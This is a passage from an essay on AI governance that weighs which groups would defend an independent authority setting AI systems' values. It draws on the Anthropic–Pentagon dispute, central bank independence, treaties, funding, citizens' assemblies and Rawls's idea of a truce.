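The groups that filed briefs for Anthropic had little else in common. Former military leaders objected to the misuse of national security powers. Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's two limits because their church opposes autonomous weapons and worries about surveillance. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials warned in October that the appeals court had let governments "punish any company that falls out of favor".

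The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute argued that Anthropic's choices about Claude's output are protected expression, and that forcing Claude to express ideas Anthropic rejects is "classic compelled speech". An authority that told Anthropic what values to build into Claude would be doing something very similar, so these groups would probably sue it.

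Some campaigners who dislike military AI did not back Anthropic. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other groups supported neither side because they considered the military's use of Claude unlawful even with Anthropic's limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued against Anthropic in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an essential military supplier should not keep control over lawful uses. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that the institute later asked the appeals court to refuse a rehearing.

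Lawyers and former judges are the most likely to want independence for its own sake, since their profession depends on officials following rules even when those officials dislike them. Doctors might defend an authority that relied on their associations for medical facts, but would stop if it rejected their advice. Both professions can sue, as doctors did over the vaccine committee, but lawsuits take months. Religious groups and campaigners are better at mobilising supporters, but they would judge the authority by whether it agreed with them. For example, the Catholic theologians who wanted limits on weapons might feel differently about a rule on abortion.

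### Foreign governments and international bodies

Governments can punish an AI company within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok after it produced sexualised images of women and children. Countries without leading AI companies also have a good reason to want an independent authority, since their citizens otherwise use models whose values come from American companies or the Chinese state.

Allied governments might defend the authority, but they would want a say in it. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept standards from an industry-funded American body, even for safety testing. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments. If the authority were purely American, foreign governments would lose little when a president took it over, because they would never have trusted it much.

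An international authority might win their loyalty but would face a more powerful attacker. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create Europe's law on online content. European leaders protested, but the ban stayed in place. Foreign central bankers who declared solidarity with Powell were also unable to hurt Trump.

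The IMF can withhold money from a government that interferes with its central bank, but no international body has similar power to protect an AI authority. Market access is the nearest substitute. The European Union could refuse to admit models from a country that had abolished its authority, but this would also deprive European businesses of those models. Governments would also quickly leave an international authority that offended them. For example, a ruling on how AI systems should describe Taiwan would cause either China or several of its rivals to leave.

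### Could these groups form a coalition?

A coalition could have much of the power that each group lacks alone. Businesses want one stable rulebook. In 2025 AI companies lobbied Congress to stop the American states from writing their own AI laws, but the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1. After that defeat, they might find a single national authority attractive. Governments fear that their citizens will absorb a rival's values, and political parties have a similar fear about each other. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg has argued that politicians who expect to lose an election favour strong independent courts, because the courts will protect them afterwards. Republicans and Democrats might accept an AI value authority for the same reason, if neither expected to stay in power.

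Such a coalition would need its members to stay loyal after a decision that hurt them. Suppose a company gains $20 million a year from having one rulebook instead of several, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that the authority makes a ruling that costs the company $150 million. Its expected loss is $15 million a year, so it comes out $5 million ahead in an average year and supports the authority. Once the expensive ruling comes, abolishing the authority would save the company $150 million and cost it $5 million a year, so loyalty would take thirty years to pay off. If a bad ruling cost only $30 million, the company would come out $17 million ahead in an average year, and loyalty would pay off in less than two years.

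Companies might stay loyal to an authority if its rulings were cheap to follow. Rulings on safety tests might well be, since a developer that fails a test can usually fix the model and try again. Moral questions also involve people who do not judge a ruling by its financial cost.

The groups that backed Anthropic would probably have split even over a rule that most of them liked. Suppose an AI value authority had ruled in 2025 that no AI system may choose and attack human targets without a person's approval. Many of the staff and the Catholic theologians would have defended the ruling. The free speech groups might have sued over it, and Microsoft would have looked for a compromise. The Department of Defense would have asked Congress to abolish the authority. If the authority had instead allowed every lawful use of AI, the department would have defended it, and the staff and theologians would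 have been among its critics. Most of these groups would not have been defending the authority's independence in either case.

| Candidate | Would lose if independence ended? | Organised? | Can hurt an attacker quickly? | Wants independence itself? | Would change sides over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Somewhat: stable rules and someone else to blame | Yes, but divided | Companies with jobs and money to move, perhaps | No | A ruling that spoils a product |
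| Their investors | Little | Large ones, yes | Yes, but more likely to attack the authority | No | A ruling that lowers profits |
| Business customers and insurers | Somewhat: products that keep working, fewer claims | Yes | Rarely | No | A rule that makes their tools refuse to work |
| AI company staff | Little | Yes, when angry | Employers yes, presidents no | A few | A ruling that allows uses they oppose |
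| Users | A little each | Briefly | Companies yes, presidents no | No | Limits on a model they like |
| Professions and civil society | Some | Yes | No, lawsuits take months | Lawyers and former judges, mostly | A ruling against their cause or advice |
| Foreign governments | Those without their own leading models | Yes | Through market access, at a cost to themselves | Only if they have a say | A ruling on a disputed territory or their own laws |

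## Ways to build support for such a body, and what they cost

No group that deals with AI today would reliably defend an AI value authority for the sake of its independence. A legislature that wanted the authority to last could give some of these groups a stronger reason to defend it, or design it so that fewer people wanted to attack it, but either choice would have drawbacks.

### Let the legislature choose the values

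The authority would make fewer enemies if somebody else made its most contested decisions. Britain runs monetary policy roughly this way. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Bank of England must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, defines price stability each year (currently as 2 percent inflation), and the Bank sets the interest rate.

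A legislature could likewise require AI systems to give the medical facts about abortion and recommend no moral position. The authority would write the tests and hear complaints. A party that opposed the rule would campaign to change the law and would gain little by abolishing the authority. If a president told the authority to ignore the law, the legislators who passed it would have a reason to object, and they could act quickly, as Tillis did when he held up nominees. But their support would extend only to the law they wrote and last only while they held their seats.

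This design gives up most of the insulation, because the values would change with the majority. Legislators who wanted somebody else to take the blame might also write only the word "fair" into the law, which would leave the hard choices to the authority again.

Regular reviews could keep legislators involved. Money Age's *‘Reforms are vital’ to BoE performance, Economic Affairs Committee says* reports that a House of Lords committee wanted Parliament to examine the Bank of England's remit and operations every five years. The committee strongly supported independence but thought the Bank had taken on too many duties. In September 2026 MPs opened an inquiry into whether the Bank's independence over monetary policy is fit for purpose, according to Investment Week's *MPs to put Bank of England independence under scrutiny in inquiry*. A fixed review date gives critics a chance to seek changes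 short of abolition, but it also gives an authority a reason to avoid unpopular rulings in the year before the review.

### An override that ministers must use in public

British law also lets the government overrule the Bank of England in an emergency. Under section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Treasury may give the Bank orders about monetary policy after consulting the governor, if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. It has to put the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months even with their approval. While it lasts, the Bank's duty to keep prices stable does not apply.

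No government appears to have used this reserve power. UKPOL's *Lord Barnett* (2014) reproduces an official answer that ministers had never used it, even during the 2008 financial crisis. Salib and Skinner's *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020) found that it was still unused, and there is no sign of an order since.

The economist Susanne Lohmann explained in 1992 why such a power might help. In her model, the government can overrule the central banker, but it suffers some penalty for doing so, such as the embarrassment of a public announcement. In normal times the penalty outweighs the gain, so the banker decides. After a severe shock the government would accept the penalty, and the banker, expecting this, adjusts interest rates just enough that the government never uses its power.

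This makes the British record hard to interpret. A blog post, Tax Research UK's *Why the Bank of England's independence is just a charade* (2015), argues that the Bank has always done what the Treasury wants because the Treasury could otherwise suspend its independence. Lohmann's model allows for some deference of this kind, but only in a crisis. The post gives no example of the Bank giving way, and a government would have to win votes in both Houses to keep an order suspending independence in force beyond 28 days.

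Salib and Skinner suggest that a narrow, public override might protect a central bank better than no override would. The US Treasury has no such power over interest rates, so presidents who wanted lower rates have relied on private pressure and public threats. A narrow power also protects ministers from requests to intervene. An older British law, from 1946, let the Treasury direct the Bank of England whenever it thought the public interest required it, and members of Parliament kept asking it to. In 1953 one wanted the Treasury to hurry the Bank into printing notes with the Queen's portrait in time for her coronation. A minister with a narrower power can answer such requests by saying that he has no authority to act on them.

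But Salib and Skinner compare only two countries, and no British government has yet set out to control the Bank as Trump did the Federal Reserve. Reform UK, a right-wing party that led the polls in late 2025, could be the first to try. City AM's *Reform UK* reports that its deputy leader wanted one or two Treasury officials on the committee that sets interest rates. A Treasury observer already attends and may speak but not vote, according to the Bank of England's account of the 1998 law. In February 2026 the party's Treasury spokesman, Robert Jenrick, was more cautious. The Independent's *Robert Jenrick to outline Reform UK plans for Bank of England* says that he promised to keep the Bank independent but to remove duties such as helping the transition to net zero emissions.

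A Reform government would not need the reserve power. Willem Buiter, a former member of the rate-setting committee quoted in Ian Tucker's *‘Captured by crypto’* (2026), points out that any government with a majority could amend the law and apply the change to a sitting governor. He expects markets would react "quite violently". The law professor Will Bateman is less sure, telling Moore in *Banks Helpless Against Any BOE Reserve Change* that fears of capital flight rest on research from the 1990s and that investors might even welcome closer coordination between the Bank and the Treasury.

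An AI value authority could have a similar override. A minister would suspend a ruling for three months, publish the reasons and ask the legislature to vote. The main benefit is that an attack would happen publicly and on a known date, so the authority's supporters would know when to act and legislators would have to take sides. The drawback is that the override would probably have no real threshold. Nobody could say what counts as an extreme moral circumstance, whereas most people can recognise an economic emergency even though no court has ruled on what the British phrase means. Ministers might therefore suspend every unpopular ruling.

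### A treaty that needs many governments to change

A treaty would give the authority organised defenders that can go to court, as the ECB did when Latvia suspended its central bank governor. A treaty can also influence a country before the country joins. Salib and Skinner note that Tony Blair's government, which was thinking of adopting the euro, knew that euro countries had to protect their central banks from political instruction. The Bank of England Act 1998 brought British law closer to that requirement.

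Protecting the body by treaty can make mistakes hard to correct. Suppose 27 countries sign a treaty that they can amend only unanimously, and one of the values in it turns out to be harmful. If each government independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a correction, the chance that all 27 agree is about 6 percent. Voters in any one country could replace their government and still be unable to change the rule. Countries with leading AI companies would have the least reason to sign, and the United States has already rejected international control of AI.

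### Money of its own

Having its own budget would protect the authority from ministers, as it does a central bank, but would not win it any defenders. The Federal Reserve funds itself mainly with interest on the bonds it owns. An AI value authority would have no such income, so it would need an endowment or a levy on AI companies.

Politicians can interfere even with a central bank's finances. Moore reports that Congress made the Federal Reserve hand over $19 billion in 2015, and that Reform UK and the Green Party both hope to save money by cutting the interest the Bank of England pays to commercial banks.

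Meta's Oversight Board shows the risk of relying on one funder. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. A founding member, writing in Just Security, acknowledges that Meta is still the only contributor but says this has not compromised the Board's independence. There is some evidence for this, since members have criticised Meta in public and the Board now recruits its own members, although Meta chose many of the first ones. But a founding member has an interest in believing the Board is independent, and we can't observe what it would have done with other funding. Meta also has little reason to threaten a body that mostly rules on single posts. The pressure would come if the Board made a decision that was costly to Meta shortly before the trust needed more money.

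The founding member proposes a fund that the whole industry pays into, like the funds that extended internet access to places companies had neglected. If the law fixed each company's share, no company could withhold its money over a ruling it disliked. But companies that pay for a regulator usually expect influence over it, and the legislature could still change the levy.

### Contracts, insurance and public purchasing

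Businesses would have more to lose from a weakened authority if their own arrangements relied on its rulings. A hospital could require its AI supplier to comply with them, and an insurer could charge less to cover systems that did. Government departments could choose to buy only systems that complied.

Suppose 200 hospitals each spend $500,000 adapting their systems whenever the rulings change, for a total of $100 million per change. If politicians would rewrite the rulings every four years and an independent authority every twelve, the hospitals would pay $300 million over twelve years under politicians but $100 million under the authority. They would therefore want independence itself, as long as they believed the authority would change the rulings less often.

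Only this design gives a large, organised group a financial reason to defend the authority's independence. It also makes the authority's mistakes harder to fix, because the hospitals that defended it against politicians would also oppose it if it tried to correct a bad ruling. Public purchasing is a weak basis for this support, since a president can change what federal agencies buy by executive order, as Trump did in 2025. Private contracts are harder for a president to change.

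### Citizens' assemblies

An assembly of randomly chosen citizens could propose or review the authority's rulings, which would give them input legitimacy. Ireland used such an assembly on abortion. In 2017, 99 citizens and a judge heard experts and campaigners from both sides and recommended ending the country's near-total ban. The law changed, however, because 66 percent of voters agreed in a referendum the following year.

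An assembly is easier to ignore if its proposals don't go to a referendum. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-citizen climate assembly unfiltered. He then dropped or weakened many of them, and the members could do nothing but complain.

Cohen and Suzor explain why assemblies can also fail to win over the public. The participants may not represent everyone an AI system affects, and whoever sets the agenda can leave out the most awkward questions. They cite interviews in which people who work on AI said that companies tend to ask the public quick, narrow questions late in development. Cohen and Suzor want people outside the process to be able to challenge its results, which requires groups that can organise, a separation of powers, and information that the company does not control.

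Cohen and Suzor write about AI companies, but a right to challenge rulings might also win an AI value authority some support. A group that lost this year could return next year with a better argument, so it would have less reason to try to abolish the body that would hear it. But hospitals and insurers want predictable rulings, so an authority that made decisions easy to reopen would lose some of the support it had gained through contracts.

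### The price of a strong ally

An authority that depends on one powerful group may start to serve it. Central banks are the obvious case to check, since they have had the same strong ally for decades.

The political scientist Christopher Adolph studied central bankers' careers in *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013), mainly in rich countries between the early 1970s and the launch of the euro. He found that careers explained substantial differences in interest rates and inflation, especially where central banks were independent. In one chapter, *Central banker careers and inflation in industrial democracies*, he classified central bankers by the jobs they held before joining the bank. He tested whether policy was tougher on inflation under those from the financial sector than under former government officials, and found that these earlier careers did influence inflation.

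Adolph thinks central bankers' careers probably influence their policies in two ways. Central bankers absorb the beliefs of the people they used to work with, and they hope for good jobs after they leave. Earlier work in a sector strongly predicts a later job there, so a former banker who keeps inflation low may be pleasing a future employer. Adolph calls groups that can reward officials in this way "shadow principals". In *The missing politics of central banks* he argues that the Federal Reserve has long been under pressure to please one such group, the financial sector.

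The evidence does not show that banks got these policies by offering central bankers jobs. A government that wants low inflation may choose a former banker for that reason, and Adolph argues that governments influence policy through the people they appoint. A central banker's background can also affect policy without any job offer. *The life experience of central bankers and monetary policy decisions*, which covers more than 200 countries, found that the growth and inflation central bankers had lived through influenced the interest rates they set, though less in advanced economies. Low inflation was also part of the purpose of most of these central banks, so a central banker who prefers it betrays the public only if she pursues it further than the law intended.

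Capture would be harder to detect in an AI value authority than in a central bank. If a central bank leaned too far towards lenders, inflation would stay below its target, and anyone could look up the figures. An authority that leaned towards AI companies might never issue a ruling that cost them much. It would have to hire people who understand AI models. Many of them would have worked for the companies and could go back for far more money. Banning them from returning would make it harder to recruit experts.

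A captured authority might also be the only kind AI companies would protect. Posen expected banks to be less loyal to a central bank that supervised them, and an AI value authority would have little to offer the companies except light supervision.

Capture can also begin with a political party. Tucker reports that Reform UK has received about £15 million since August 2025 from a donor who holds a stake in a cryptocurrency company. Charlie Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, worries about any governor appointed on the understanding that they will favour particular interests. The donor's lawyers deny that his donations are meant to influence appointments. Andrew Tyrie, a former chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wants Parliament to be able to veto a governor's appointment or dismissal. The committee already has that power over the head of the OBR. The same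 veto would give an AI value authority some protection against capture and attack, provided the governing party did not control the committee.

### Should the authority be easy to overrule?

A lack of defenders is a defect only if the authority ought to survive. Some people would see it as a safeguard, because voters could easily take back a power that nobody would fight to keep.

Opponents of an AI value authority can draw on two arguments from political philosophy, both of which Rost summarises. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better than other people gives someone the right to command them. Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever somebody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. By his standard, a wise and kind authority would still dominate people who had no effective way to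 contest its rulings.

The weakness of this position is that anyone powerful, not only voters, can easily overrule a body without defenders. Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee without asking voters or Congress. A large AI company could also persuade a minister in private to cancel a ruling. Voters are safer with a body that only a legislature acting in public can overrule. Such a body needs some protection and probably some defenders.

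Supporters of durable protection argue that, without it, each new government would rewrite the values of systems that millions of people use. A party that promised neutral AI systems while in opposition might find the promise hard to keep in office, which is the problem of time inconsistency again. Users would not know whether an answer reflected a considered rule or the result of the last election.

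Governments change the law on marriage, drugs and schools after elections, and most people accept this even when they dislike the result. AI values need stronger protection than these laws only if they differ in some important way. The best candidate for such a difference is that people increasingly get political information from AI systems. A government that controls how these systems describe it could influence the election meant to hold it to account. This is a good reason to protect rulings on how AI systems treat parties and governments, but a much weaker reason to protect rulings on abortion or good manners.

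### A truce or an agreement

Whether an authority lasts and whether it has a right to decide are separate questions. The philosopher John Rawls drew a related contrast in *Political Liberalism* (1993), using the example of Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. Each side believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, and they tolerated each other only because neither could win. Rawls called this a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while power stays balanced.

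Rawls contrasted the truce with a society whose members accept toleration as right, each for reasons from their own beliefs. They go on tolerating their neighbours even when they are strong enough to stop. He later called this "stability for the right reasons".

Much of the support for independent bodies seems to last only while it serves the supporters' interests. Investors back a central bank while inflation would cost them money. In Ginsburg's account, politicians protect courts because they expect to lose elections, so politicians who expected to win every time would not have this reason. Treaties and contracts can also keep an AI value authority in place for decades without persuading anyone that it has a right to decide.

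A truce may be good enough for interest rates, because most people want stable prices anyway. It is worse for contested values, since the losing side would spend those decades under rules it never accepted. Under Rawls's principle of legitimacy, as Rost describes it, all reasonable citizens should be able to endorse the essentials of the constitution under which people use power, but they need not agree with each decision. Opponents of a ruling on abortion could therefore regard it as legitimate if they accepted how the authority reached it and how they could get it changed.

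Rawls also thought a truce could grow into something better, as people who first accepted fair rules out of self-interest saw them work and came to value them. So an AI value authority might reasonably begin with self-interested allies, but it would have to survive long enough and behave well enough for others to change their minds.

### A new government and an unpopular ruling

Suppose an AI value authority has ruled that AI systems must not act as romantic partners, because some users become dependent on them. Polls show that 65 percent of voters oppose the ruling, and a party that promises to reverse it wins the election. How quickly the party could do so would depend on the authority's design. The delays here are rough guesses.

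| Design | What the government would have to do | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature sets the values | Pass an ordinary law | Months |
| Open override | Publish an order and win a vote, then pass a law before the order expires | Weeks |
| Treaty | Persuade every other member, or leave | Years |
| Own funding | Nothing extra | None |
| Contracts, insurance and purchasing | Pass a law over the objections of businesses that have adapted | Months or longer |
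| Citizens' assembly | Call a new assembly, or reject its advice openly | Up to a year |

Those who want an easily overruled authority have the better argument here. The experts may be right that the companions harm some users, but adults disagree about how much risk they should be free to take, and the voters have decided. If the voters are wrong, a later government can restore the ruling. A treaty that kept it in force for years would put the authority's interests ahead of those of the people it was supposed to serve. A short delay would still be useful because opinion can shift quickly once people stop being angry, and a published order would force the government to answer the evidence of harm.

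Suppose the same government wants to reverse another ruling, under which AI systems must judge its record by the same standards as its opponents'. Its supporters think the systems are biased against it, and 65 percent of voters agree. The majority is as large as before, but this reversal could affect what voters hear before they next have a chance to correct it. In Jakesch's experiment, most people did not notice that a slanted AI assistant was influencing them. The case for durable protection is therefore much stronger here. By Rawls's contrast, if the government demanded equal treatment in opposition but dropped the demand on taking office, it had only ever accepted the rule as a truce.

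One option would be to let a simple majority openly override most rulings, but to delay any change to the rules on treating parties equally until after the next election. The delay would remove most of the temptation for a government to change those rules in its own favour, because it might be out of office by the time the change took effect. However, somebody would have to decide which rulings deserved the stronger protection. The government would probably argue that a ruling on its own record was an ordinary one, and a court that disagreed would itself need defenders.
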